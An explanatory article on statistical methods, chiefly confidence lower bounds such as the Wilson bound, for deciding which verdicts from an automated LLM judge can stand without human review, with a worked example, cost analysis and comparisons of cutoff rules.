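# Confidence lower bounds for deciding how many evaluation items an automated judge can handle without human review

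## The decision: which verdicts can stand without human review

Teams that build or study AI systems often have to grade thousands of outputs, checking whether a chatbot's reply was safe, an answer was correct, or a software agent finished its task. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many teams use an automated judge, usually a language model, to give a verdict on each item in an evaluation queue. Because judges make mistakes, teams commonly let the judge's verdicts stand on part of the queue and have people review the rest. A confidence lower bound on the judge's accuracy helps a team decide how large the unreviewed part can be. The team computes the bound from a small sample of human-checked items, using a method that puts it below the judge's true accuracy in a stated proportion of samples, typically 95%.

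*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether language models comply with norms of research integrity. Two judges graded 21,600 responses, and three people independently labelled 1,000 of them. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority in 90.8% of 997 valid cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.5% of 973. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* that agreement figures like these, though common, do not settle whether to use a judge. That decision depends on how much work a team can hand to the judge while keeping errors within a tolerable limit, and the answer must also hold for later batches. Their paper is a preprint, like much of the recent work on the subject, so its results deserve some caution.

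### The setting and a running example

Suppose a team has a queue of 10,000 items, each with a verdict from an automated judge. The team draws 200 items at random and asks people to label them. These human labels are the reference labels, and the judge's verdict on an item counts as right when it matches the reference label. The 200 items make up the calibration set.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, draw their calibration items at random from the same unlabelled pool that the automated system will label, so the two groups differ only by chance. A team that calibrated on last month's items, or on the ones that looked odd, would be measuring its judge on a different population of items from the one it will label.

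The team also chooses an accuracy target and a confidence level. The accuracy target is the lowest accuracy the team will tolerate among items that nobody reviews. In this example it is 90%, which leaves an error budget of 10%. The confidence level is 95%, which means that if the team repeated the whole exercise with fresh random samples, at most one sample in twenty should lead it to approve a rule whose true accuracy is below the target. Approving such a rule is called a false certification. Huang and colleagues instead guarantee that the error rate stays within its target on average over repetitions, so the error rate in a single run can exceed that target.

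Each verdict comes with a judge score, a number used to rank the items from the most to the least trustworthy verdict. The 200 labelled items look as follows when ranked by this score.

| Labelled items, from the highest score down | Wrong verdicts | Observed accuracy | Corresponding part of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 80 | 1 | 98.8% | 4,000 items |
| Top 120 | 5 | 95.8% | 6,000 items |
| Top 150 | 9 | 94.0% | 7,500 items |
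| All 200 | 16 | 92.0% | 10,000 items |

The score helps identify wrong verdicts, though imperfectly. They become more frequent further down the list, with 1 among the first 80 items, 4 among the next 40, 4 among the next 30 and 7 among the last 50.

### Accuracy on all items, accuracy among automated items, and the automated share

An automated item is one whose judge verdict, favourable or not, stands without human review. If the team automates every item whose score s lies above some cutoff c, three quantities describe the result:

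- accuracy on all items = Pr(verdict right)
- accuracy among automated items = Pr(verdict right, given s > c)
- automated share = Pr(s > c)

With the cutoff just below the 120th labelled item, the judge's observed accuracy is 92% on all labelled items and 95.8% on the automated ones, which make up 60% of the total. The judge was right on 115 of the 120 items above the cutoff and on 69 of the 80 below it (86.3%), and the weighted average, 0.60 × 95.8% + 0.40 × 86.3%, is 92%. Raising the cutoff automates fewer items in exchange for higher accuracy on those items. It doesn't change accuracy on all items, which depends on the judge and the queue.

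Machine-learning papers usually call the automated share "coverage" and the error rate within it "selective risk". In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used an image classifier that was right on 93.5% of validation pictures in a standard collection. They set a 1% limit on selective risk, and their method kept the classifier's answers on 78.6% of the test pictures. Of those answers, 0.92% were wrong.

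The accuracy target in the running example applies only to the automated items. Error budgets from papers that count errors differently cannot be used here unchanged. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) applies its budget to the whole finished dataset, including the items that experts labelled. The 5 errors above the 120-item cutoff are 4.2% of the automated items but only 2.5% of all 200 items. A 10% budget is therefore looser under that paper's definition. If the judge handled half of a dataset and the experts made no errors, a fifth of the judge's verdicts could be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead limits the fraction of truly unsafe responses that escape human review.

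A target of 90% is also an average, so it guarantees nothing about a particular item. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) make this point about their own targets in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. In the running example, the top 150 items are 94% accurate overall, but those ranked 121 to 150 are only 87% accurate, which is below the target.

### Why a bound of 0.88 does not automate 88% of the queue

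In the example, the 95% lower bound on the judge's accuracy across all items is about 0.88, using the formula in "The Wilson lower bound and its alternatives". The bound applies to the share of verdicts that are right, so it doesn't justify automating 88% of the queue. To pick out the right verdicts, a team needs the judge score, which this bound doesn't use.

Suppose the judge's accuracy were known to be exactly 88%, so that 1,200 of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong. If the score were pure noise, any portion of the queue chosen by score would be about 88% accurate, so none would meet a 90% target and the team could automate nothing. If the score ranked every right verdict above every wrong one, the team could automate all 8,800 right verdicts plus 977 wrong ones and still meet the target, a share of nearly 98%. At the same accuracy, then, the team could automate almost any share, depending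 on how well the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If the accuracy were known to be 91%, the team could automate the whole queue at a 90% target, even with a useless score.

Alves and Vermeersch measured this spread on real data. A language model with 2 billion parameters answered 10,705 questions and got 81% of them right. Several methods then scored each answer's chance of being correct, and the study compared how many answers each method could exempt from review at an accuracy target of 95%. The items were answers rather than verdicts, but the arithmetic is the same. A perfect score would have automated about 85% of the answers. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state automated 62.1%, and the best method that read only the text automated 22.7%. Prompting the same model to judge its own answers gave a score that automated 0.5%, partly because the score took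 only 13 distinct values across all the answers, which left very few places to put a cutoff.

These results come from one small model, almost entirely on one question-answering dataset, and a larger judge might well score better. The cutoffs also make no allowance for sampling error, although the 62.1% was almost unchanged in a check on held-out answers. The gap between 0.5% and 62.1% is too wide for these limitations to explain.

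### An all-or-nothing gate and a cutoff

There are two usable ways to turn a calibration set into a decision. The first is an all-or-nothing gate, which compares the lower bound on overall accuracy with the target. If the bound reaches the target, all verdicts stand; if it falls short, people review everything. In the running example, the bound is 0.88 and the target is 0.90, so people review every item, even though the judge was right on 92% of the labelled items. The gate has two advantages: it needs no judge scores, and it uses all 200 labels for one estimate. It is the only option when a judge's scores are missing or nearly constant.

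With a cutoff, the team automates the items whose judge score is above it and sends the rest to people. The gate is the special case in which the cutoff is below every score. With a stricter cutoff, the automated verdicts are more accurate, but fewer labelled items fall above it (80 instead of 200 at the top of the table), so the team knows that accuracy less precisely. The section "From a bound to an automated share" covers how to choose a cutoff.

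*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports experiments that show how much a cutoff can help. The judges picked the better of two summaries, and a verdict was right when it matched the majority of human annotators. The target was 90% agreement. The experimenters split the data at random 1,000 times, each time calibrating on 500 items at a confidence level of 90%. When every GPT-4 verdict stood, no run reached the target. With cutoffs, the method automated 55.7% of the items on average and reached the target in 90.8% of the runs. On chatbot replies, with a target of 85%, again no run succeeded without a cutoff, but with cutoffs the method automated 63.2% of the items on average and succeeded in 91.0% of the runs.

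The comparison is imperfect because the method with cutoffs also used a cascade of three models, which passed an item to a stronger judge when a weaker one's confidence was too low. The judges are also old, and a better one would pass the gate more often. Still, the finding that GPT-4 fell short of the target on the full set of items does not depend on the cascade, and the cutoff allowed automation on the items where the target could be met.

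Jung and colleagues also examined the chatbot comparisons that fell below the cutoff. Human annotators agreed with the majority choice 81.5% of the time on those, against 90.2% on the automated ones. People were more divided on the items sent to human review, so their review settles those items less firmly than it would settle the automated ones.

A cutoff depends on the score it is applied to. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe two common sources for this score: the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its verdict, and the consistency of its verdicts when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In their system, an uncertain judge tries again with evidence from a web search, and the item is marked for human review only if the judge is still uncertain. Repetition gives a coarse score. For example, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective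 Auditing* takes eight judgments per response and uses the fraction that are "safe", which allows at most nine values.

If the score estimates the chance that an item is good, verdicts at both very low and very high scores are trustworthy, so a team can use two cutoffs. Gan and colleagues use two cutoffs for software agents, automatically rejecting attempts with very low scores, releasing those with very high scores and sending the rest to human reviewers. They bound the two kinds of error separately because rejecting a successful attempt and releasing a failed one have different consequences.

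Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that the score rank items sensibly. It need not be a correct probability, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same items above a correspondingly moved cutoff. But when Jung and colleagues, as one of their comparisons, treated GPT-4's confidence as a probability and automated every item that scored at least 0.9, they reached the 90% target in only 42.0% of runs on summaries. The equivalent rule at 0.85 for chatbot replies succeeded in 0.1% of runs. Confidence may also be of very little use on some kinds of item. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and passes the others to a stronger language model, reports that every judge it tested was near chance yet confident on prose with no reference answer.

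One of the three quantities, the share of items above the cutoff, needs no human labels. The judge can score all 10,000 items, so the team can count how many lie above any cutoff. The calibration set gives an estimate of 40% (80 of 200 items), which could easily be off by seven percentage points in either direction; the count has no such error. The running example assumes that the counts match the sample, which gives the round numbers in the table. (The 200 labelled items already have human verdicts, so in practice the rule governs the other 9,800.) Only the accuracy among the automated items remains uncertain, so all the statistical effort goes into estimating it.

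### Single verdicts and average scores

Many evaluations produce an average and never act on a single verdict. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 195 everyday conversations, three times each, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It reports each model's safety rate, the percentage of conversations that the judge marked as safe. People checked the judge on 300 conversations, but all the reported rates use the judge's verdicts. Errors affect an average differently than they affect a single verdict.

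Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Suppose that 75% of a system's responses are correct. The judge then wrongly rejects 7.5% of all responses and wrongly accepts another 7.5%. These errors cancel, so the judge reports the correct rate of 75% on average, even though 15% of its verdicts are wrong. If only 50% of the responses were correct, the same judge would report 60% on average. A team can use a human-labelled calibration set to estimate both error rates and correct the average (see "Rare classes and unequal errors").

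No such correction can fix individual verdicts, because it uses the frequency of each kind of error, which does not show which responses the judge got wrong. Gan and colleagues describe decisions about single items as "a different estimand" (a different quantity to estimate) from an average over the whole set. A team that only wants to compare two systems can leave every verdict unchanged and correct the totals. It should not average over the automated items alone, because a cutoff selects items on which the judge is confident, and a system may score quite differently on those than on the full set.

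A team that releases an output, deletes it or trains a model on it is acting on the verdict for that output alone. An opposite mistake on another item does not undo the damage from a wrong verdict. The running example is such a case, so each of the 16 wrong verdicts counts in full against the error budget if no human reviews its item.

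## Why the observed accuracy promises too much

In the running example, the judge's observed accuracy, or point estimate, is 92%. This is above the 90% target, so a team relying on it would automate all 10,000 items. The lower bound is 88%, so a team using that instead would have people review every item. The bound is lower because it allows for sampling error, which the point estimate leaves out. If the team also uses the labels to choose a cutoff, selection becomes a further problem.

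### Sampling error

By chance, a random sample can contain fewer of the judge's mistakes than its fair share. Suppose the judge's true accuracy is 88%, so that each sampled verdict has a 12% chance of being wrong. The number of wrong verdicts W among 200 items then follows a binomial distribution, and the judge appears to meet the 90% target whenever W is 20 or less:

Pr(W ≤ 20) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(200−k), summed over k from 0 to 20, = 0.227

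C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 200. A judge whose true accuracy is two points below the target therefore passes in more than one in five samples. The same calculation for other levels of true accuracy gives the following results.

| True accuracy | Chance of observing at least 90% on 200 items |
|---|---|
| 85% | 2.5% |
| 88% | 22.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% |
| 92% | 87.8% |

The check works well against a judge that is clearly bad, but it does little better than chance when the judge is close to the target. A judge with a true accuracy of exactly 90% passes slightly more than half the time because a sample with exactly 20 errors counts as a pass. A judge at 89.9% is falsely certified nearly as often.

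With 16 errors, the judge in the running example more than meets the accuracy requirement on the sample, but its true accuracy could still be too low. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% would make 16 errors or fewer in about 21% of samples. At 88%, that would happen in only 4.6% of samples, which is why the 95% lower bound is about 0.88.

A strict cutoff makes the problem worse, because fewer labelled items lie above it. If the team had 50 labelled items above a cutoff and the true accuracy there was 88%, it would observe an accuracy of at least 90% in 43.5% of samples. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies when a model should decline to judge a scientific claim, gives a general limit on this risk. With n labelled items above a cutoff, the chance that the observed error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). This limit is conservative, and it takes 738 items to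 bring it below 5% for a five-point miss. It also applies only to a cutoff fixed without looking at the labels, so it doesn't cover a team that uses them to search for a good cutoff.

### Choosing the cutoff that looks best

Badshah and colleagues describe the observed error rate at a cutoff fixed in advance as unbiased, meaning correct on average, but add that it may still understate the true rate on any one calibration set. A team acts only on samples that meet its accuracy target, and observed accuracy in those samples tends to be too high. Among the samples in which the 88% judge reaches the 90% target, its observed accuracy averages 91.0%, three points above its true accuracy.

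Trying several cutoffs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose the judge score is useless, so the true accuracy is 88% at every cutoff. The team looks at the four cutoffs in the running example (the top 80, 120, 150 and 200 items) and picks the loosest one with an observed accuracy of at least 90%. A check on all 200 items alone would pass in 22.7% of samples, and a check on the top 80 alone in 36.7%, because observed accuracy varies more in a smaller group. A team that tries all four finds a passing cutoff in 47.6% of samples, all of them false certifications. If the team could place the cutoff after any item, it would find a passing one in at least 88% of samples, because the top-ranked item would pass by itself that often.

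A useful score reduces the risk, because the true accuracy at the strictest cutoffs is then above the 90% target. The remaining risk is mostly near the cutoff where the true accuracy drops below 90%. As the cutoff is loosened, the observed accuracy fluctuates around the true accuracy, and the rule picks the last cutoff at which the observed accuracy is still high enough. That cutoff tends to be too loose, because a run of lucky labels can keep the observed accuracy high past the correct stopping point.

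The option that looks best in a sample usually looks better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) applies the term to policies that people choose with a model fitted to data. The promised gains from these policies are too large for the same reason.

Adding a small safety margin does not always fix this problem. *LEC* (2025) proposes taking the loosest cutoff at which the number of errors, plus one, fits the budget. This rule aims to keep the error rate within budget on average over calibration sets. In the running example, the errors plus one come to 17 out of 200, or 8.5%, which is within budget, so this rule also automates the whole queue. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact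 counterexample, with independent random items, in which the rule's error rate exceeds the budget even on average.

The rule keeps a running total. With an error budget of α, each correct verdict above the cutoff lowers the total by α, and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. The total goes up and down as the cutoff loosens, so the loosest cutoff that passes may do so only because of a temporary dip. Wang and colleagues instead start from a cutoff that separate labels have shown to be safe by some margin, and they allow only a limited number of further items beyond it. In their question-answering experiments, this kept more answers than the starting cutoff did, but the method could certify little when the margin was small.

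### Point estimates and bounds in experiments

Jung and colleagues also tested the point-estimate rule on their 1,000 random splits of the data. For each split, they took the loosest cutoff at which the observed disagreement with people was below the limit. The datasets were TL;DR (the summaries), ChatArena (the chatbot replies) and Auto-J, a smaller benchmark built for testing judges. The calibration set held 392 items for Auto-J and 500 for the other two.

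Their own method replaces the observed rate with a confidence bound at a level of 90%, so at least 900 of the 1,000 runs should meet the target. ("From a bound to an automated share" explains how it moves from one cutoff to the next.)

| Dataset and target | GPT-4, point-estimate cutoff: runs that met the target | Average automated share | Three judges, bounded cutoffs: runs that met the target | Average automated share |
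|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 47.5% | 57.7% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 54.4% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 90.2% | 42.6% |

The success rates near one half are expected, because the rule loosens the cutoff until the observed accuracy just reaches the target. The true accuracy at that cutoff is therefore close to the target and about as likely to be below it as above. Weaker judges mostly gave similar results. With GPT-3.5, for example, point-estimate cutoffs succeeded in 57.2% of runs on ChatArena and 52.1% on Auto-J. The rate was higher on TL;DR, at 79.0%, but GPT-3.5 handled only 9.4% of the items there.

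The experiment does not isolate how much the bound reduces the automated share. The reduction looks close to zero in the table, but the methods also used different judges. The bounded method used the whole cascade (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), while each point-estimate test used one judge. With the same judge, scores and labels, a bound can never allow a looser cutoff than the point estimate, because every cutoff that passes with the bound also passes without it. The bounded method's higher share on ChatArena, 63.2% against 60.9%, must therefore come from the other differences between the methods.

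With the bound, the success rates on three datasets with different targets are all close to the 90% that the method was set to deliver. The bound is therefore a more likely explanation for these rates than the extra judges.

The success rate also doesn't measure how far a run falls short, since runs with 84.9% and 80% agreement both fail an 85% target. On ChatArena, the bounded method's average agreement was 85.8%, less than a point above the target. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that point-estimate cutoffs often miss the target, but much weaker evidence that they miss it by a lot.

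A newer judge would probably let a team automate more items than these old models do, but it would not make the point-estimate rule more likely to meet the accuracy target. The rule loosens the cutoff until even a better judge's accuracy is close to the target, unless the judge is accurate enough to stay well above it on the whole queue.

Newer evidence casts doubt on how reliably the bounded method works. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer open models and an 85% target throughout. In one chain of judges, the method of Jung and colleagues met the target in 90.2% of runs on chatbot replies, but in only 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to judge scores that do not rank verdicts reliably. Training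 a better score raised the two lower figures to 79.2% and 51.6%, still well below 90%. Their preprint has no point-estimate comparison, so it doesn't show whether ignoring sampling error would have done worse on the same data.

### When point estimates hold up

Alves and Vermeersch chose their cutoffs by point estimate, and most of the evidence they report is favourable. In their study of 10,705 answers, they chose the lowest cutoff for each accuracy target at which the answers above it reached the target. To test whether these cutoffs were too optimistic, they divided the answers into ten parts. For each part, they chose a cutoff on the other nine and measured it on that part.

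The best score, from a classifier that reads the model's internal state, met the 90%, 95% and 97% targets on the held-out answers. At the 95% target, the automated share was 61.9%, nearly the same as the 62.1% found when the cutoff was chosen and tested on the same answers.

Sample size explains much of this. Nine tenths of the data is about 9,600 answers, and at the 95% target about 6,000 of them lay above the cutoff. The standard error, the typical size of sampling error, is then about 0.3 percentage points, compared with nearly 2 points for the 120 items above the cutoff in the running example. The study had so many labels because a program graded the answers against an answer key, whereas the team in the example has to pay people to label its 200 items.

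The same study shows how accuracy can miss the target when few items lie above the cutoff. At the 97% accuracy target, a simpler classifier that read only the text kept about 300 answers, less than 3% of the total. Its accuracy on held-out answers was 94.2%, an error rate of 5.8% and nearly twice the intended 3%.

The held-out answers also came from the same question sets as the rest. When Alves and Vermeersch applied the best score to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, accuracy at a fixed cutoff fell from 95% to 88%. The drop came from a change in the questions and in how well the model answered them, so a confidence bound from the original sample wouldn't have prevented it. (The section "Related items, changing queues and wrong labels" covers such changes.) Alves and Vermeersch state that they offer no finite-sample guarantee. Both work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded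 the study.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) gives similar advice. Jev, the cheap judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, returns probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of writing text. The study compared its verdicts with human annotations or reference answers in up to 47 language varieties. For users who care about both accuracy and the automated share, it recommends the threshold that keeps the most verdicts while meeting their target accuracy, which is the loosest-passing-cutoff rule.

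Accepting only verdicts above a confidence threshold is attractive because, in the study, those verdicts were more accurate. When Jev checked whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, it was right 89.6% of the time. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.7, which made up 81.7% of the total, it was right 94.9% of the time. At a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 98.5% of the time, but only 47.0% of the verdicts remained. These figures come from 14,306 verdicts, so the sampling error is probably small, although the verdicts are not independent because they cover the same 311 questions in 23 languages.

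The results are much less certain when Jev rates replies on a five-level scale, yet Liu and colleagues say their advice applies particularly to rating tasks. Only 218 of 12,658 ratings (1.7%) had a confidence of at least 0.95, and 151 of those (69.3%) matched the human rating. The study reports these accuracies without intervals, but even if the ratings were independent, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 63% to 75%. A user with a 69% target who followed the advice would accept this cutoff with little idea of whether the true accuracy exceeded it.

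For a related task, sending doubtful items to a stronger model, the same study chose its cutoffs on a development set and measured the result on separate items. It also recommends that readers use a development set. Measuring accuracy on fresh labels removes the effect of selection, because the labels used to choose the cutoff play no part in the measurement. Sampling error remains, so the team still needs a bound on the measured accuracy.

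### Whether expected cost is enough

A team might object that it doesn't need to be sure of meeting the target in this particular queue. Suppose a human review costs one unit and a wrong verdict that nobody catches costs ten. Automating an item saves one unit if the verdict is right and loses nine if it is wrong, so automation breaks even at an accuracy of 90%. The total cost rises linearly with the number of errors, so the expected cost depends only on the expected accuracy. Over many such decisions, queues that turn out better than expected offset those that turn out worse.

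This objection is correct under its assumptions. If the judge is 92% accurate, automating the whole queue saves 10,000 reviews and causes 800 errors, which are equivalent to 8,000 reviews, for a net gain of 2,000 reviews. If the judge is 88% accurate, the team has a net loss of 2,000 reviews. A team that considered the two accuracies equally likely would expect to break even, and one that considered 92% more likely would expect to gain from automating. A team that uses a strict lower bound gives up that expected gain to avoid the possible loss. A team with linear costs, many similar decisions and enough money to absorb the loss from a bad queue has no reason to do so.

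Even so, expected accuracy differs from observed accuracy. If the team starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 184 right verdicts out of 200 give an expected accuracy of 91.6%. But if its earlier judges averaged 85% on similar work, and it gives that experience as much weight as 100 labelled items, the expected accuracy is (184 + 85) / 300, or 89.7%. That is below the break-even point, so the linear-cost team would not automate the whole queue either.

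The argument also does not support choosing the loosest cutoff that passes. If the observed error rates are the true rates and one error is as bad as ten reviews, the four options in the running example compare as follows.

| Items automated | Reviews saved | Expected errors | Cost of errors, in reviews | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
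| 7,500 | 7,500 | 450 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Automating the whole queue gives the smallest saving of the four, although its observed accuracy of 92% is above the 90% break-even point. The accurate verdicts at the top of the list offset the poor ones at the bottom. Items ranked 121 to 150 are only 87% accurate and the last 50 are 86% accurate, so automating either group loses money. A team minimises its expected cost by stopping where the accuracy of the next items falls below 90%, which happens well before the average does.

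If this team picks the cutoff with the largest apparent saving, the winner's curse inflates its forecast of 3,500 reviews too. The choice may still be a good one, but the team should check the forecast on new labels before putting it into a budget. The counterexample from Wang and colleagues is a more serious problem. The running total in their paper is this team's cost function divided by 10, so a right verdict counts −0.1 instead of −1 and a wrong one 0.9 instead of 9. When the average total is above zero, as it is in the counterexample, the team does worse on average than if it reviewed everything. Taking the loosest cutoff that passes can therefore be a mistake even for someone who cares only about averages.

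The case for a bound is much stronger when the target is a hard limit. A contract may require that at least 90% of unreviewed verdicts be right, or a team may have published that figure as a property of its dataset. Falling just short then brings a penalty that higher accuracy in another queue does not cancel. If the team again starts with no view about the judge, 16 errors in 200 leave about a 20% chance that the true accuracy is below 90%. If the harm is proportional to the number of errors, the expected accuracy already accounts for that possibility. Under a hard limit, the team has to decide whether that chance of breaking its promise is acceptable, and the point estimate doesn't show how high the chance is.

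Some errors may also cost more than others. Alves and Vermeersch suggest setting the accuracy target by the severity of mistakes, with a higher target for entries in a patient record than for labels on support tickets, where mistakes are easy to undo. That works when all the errors in a queue are about equally serious. But suppose 2 of the 16 wrong verdicts in the running example released unsafe outputs, at a cost of 100 reviews each, and the other 14 cost 5 reviews each. Automating those 200 items would save 200 reviews, but the errors would cost the equivalent of 270, even though the judge was 92% accurate. Most of that cost comes from two observed errors, and a different random sample could easily have contained none of them or five. Expected cost is still the right quantity for a team that can bear the risk, but 200 labels may give only a very rough estimate of it.

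## The Wilson lower bound and its alternatives

A lower bound on accuracy is the lowest true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the labelled sample. In the running example, with 184 correct verdicts out of 200, it is about 88%. There are several formulas for the bound, and they disagree most when the sample contains few or no errors.

### Deriving the Wilson bound

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, trace the Wilson bound to a 1927 paper by Wilson. The team derives the bound by applying a score test to every possible value a of the true accuracy. If the true accuracy were a, the observed accuracy p on n labelled items would average a over many samples, with a standard error of √(a(1−a)/n). The test rejects the value a when p is more than z standard errors above it. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z is 1.645, because a normally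 distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time.

In the running example, p is 0.92 and n is 200. For a candidate of 90%, the standard error is 2.12 percentage points, so the observed accuracy is 0.94 standard errors above the candidate and the test does not reject it. For 88%, the standard error is 2.30 points and the distance is 1.74 standard errors, so the test rejects it. The lower bound L is the value where rejection stops. Agresti (2012) describes confidence intervals in general as the set of values that a test does not reject.

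At the boundary, the distance is exactly z standard errors:

p − L = z√(L(1−L)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in L:

(1 + z²/n)L² − (2p + z²/n)L + p² = 0

Its smaller root is the Wilson lower bound:

L = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 184 right verdicts out of 200, this becomes:

L = [0.92 + 0.0068 − 1.645 × √(0.000368 + 0.000017)] / 1.0135 = 0.883

The formula works as if the team had added about 2.7 (z²) imaginary items to the sample, half of them right and half wrong. This lowers the estimate from 92% to 91.4%. The formula then subtracts 3.2 points for sampling error.

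### The pass mark

A team that only wants to compare the bound with its accuracy target T can skip the long formula. L reaches T exactly when the test rejects every accuracy below T, which happens when

p ≥ T + z√(T(1−T)/n)

With a target of 90% and 200 labels, the right-hand side is 0.90 + 1.645 × 0.0212, or 93.5%. The judge therefore needs at least 187 correct verdicts, so it can make at most 13 errors. The judge in the example made 16, so it fails. The rule depends only on the target, the confidence level and the number of labels, so a team can calculate the pass mark before labeling starts.

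A common mistake is to treat the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval as a one-sided 95% bound. Statistical software usually prints the two-sided interval, which uses z = 1.96 and leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) explains that each end of such an interval is a one-sided bound at a higher level, so the lower end of a 95% interval is a 97.5% lower bound. In the running example, this mistake lowers the bound from 0.883 to 0.874 and raises the pass mark from 187 to 189. A team that wants a one-sided 95% bound can use the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval.

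This shortcut works only for intervals that divide the error equally between their ends, and some exact intervals do not. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) recommends building intervals from a single two-sided test, because they are less conservative than those built from two one-sided tests. That advice doesn't help a team that needs only a lower bound, because the chance of error at the lower end alone can then be more than half the total. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) adds that some of these shorter intervals behave oddly. For one of them, the 90% interval can extend beyond the 95% interval.

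### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level describes how often the bound would hold over repeated calibration samples. Badshah and colleagues likewise define the probability in their guarantee over the randomness of the calibration data. Suppose 1,000 teams each drew 200 items at random from the same queue and computed a 95% lower bound. The judge's true accuracy on that queue would be fixed, but the bounds would vary. A team whose sample had 12 errors would get 0.906, and one whose sample had 24 errors would get 0.837. About 950 of the bounds should lie at or below the true accuracy, but no team could tell from its own sample whether its bound was among the roughly 50 that were too high.

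Like the accuracy target, a bound of 0.883 applies to average accuracy across items, not to single items. The probability that this judge's true accuracy is above 0.883 also depends on the team's prior beliefs, so it is not necessarily 95%. A team with no prior view of the judge would be 95% sure that its true accuracy is above 0.882. For the team in the previous section whose earlier judges averaged 85%, the corresponding value would be 0.866.

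The level also doesn't limit the share of a team's approvals that are mistaken, because the 5% is the risk for each judge that is just below the target. If a team tests 20 such judges, it should expect to approve about one of them, and any approval will be a false certification. A team that uses the same rule but tests mostly excellent judges will make very few false certifications.

The formulas assume that each labelled item is drawn independently, but the team in the running example takes 200 different items from a queue of 10,000. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, note that the difference is negligible when the population is much larger than the sample. Correcting for it here would shrink the standard error by about 1%, so ignoring it makes the bound slightly too low. The section "Related items, changing queues and wrong labels" covers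 related items, which are a more serious departure from this assumption.

### Five bounds on the same data

Four other bounds are in common use or turn up often in papers on automated judges.

The Wald bound, p − z√(p(1−p)/n), is the formula in most introductory textbooks. It differs from Wilson's only in that it computes the standard error from the observed accuracy instead of the candidate accuracy.

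Clopper and Pearson introduced the exact bound in 1934. It replaces the normal curve with the binomial distribution itself. The bound is the true accuracy L at which a judge would get X or more verdicts right in exactly 5% of samples, where X is the number the judge actually got right:

Σ C(n, k) × L^k × (1−L)^(n−k), summed over k from X to n, = 0.05

The solution is a quantile of a beta distribution, and you can compute it in a spreadsheet with BETA.INV(0.05, X, n−X+1). If every verdict in the sample is right, the bound is 0.05^(1/n). Badshah and colleagues use the same method to compute an upper bound on the error rate among the verdicts their system accepts. An upper bound of 11.9% on the error rate is equivalent to a lower bound of 88.1% on accuracy.

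The Jeffreys bound is Bayesian. Its prior distribution puts slightly more weight on accuracies near 0 and 100% than on those in the middle, and the bound is the accuracy with 95% of the updated distribution above it. The formula is BETA.INV(0.05, X+½, n−X+½), which amounts to adding half a right verdict and half a wrong one to the data.

The Hoeffding bound comes from the general limit on sampling error in "Why the observed accuracy promises too much". The one-sided version drops the factor of 2 from that limit and gives p − √(ln(20)/2n) at the 95% level.

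The table applies all five to the running example and to a smaller sample without errors. The third and fourth columns assume the 90% target and 200 labels.

| Bound | 184 right of 200 | Wrong verdicts allowed | Chance that a judge at exactly 90% passes | 52 right of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.888 | 14 | 9.3% | 1.000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.884 | 13 | 5.7% | 0.964 |
| Wilson | 0.883 | 13 | 5.7% | 0.951 |
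| Exact | 0.881 | 12 | 3.2% | 0.944 |
| Hoeffding | 0.833 | 2 | below 0.001% | 0.830 |

All five bounds lead to the same decision about the running example, because 16 errors are too many even under the Wald bound, which is the most lenient. Three of the bounds are within 0.3 points of each other, while the Wald bound is higher and the Hoeffding bound is lower.

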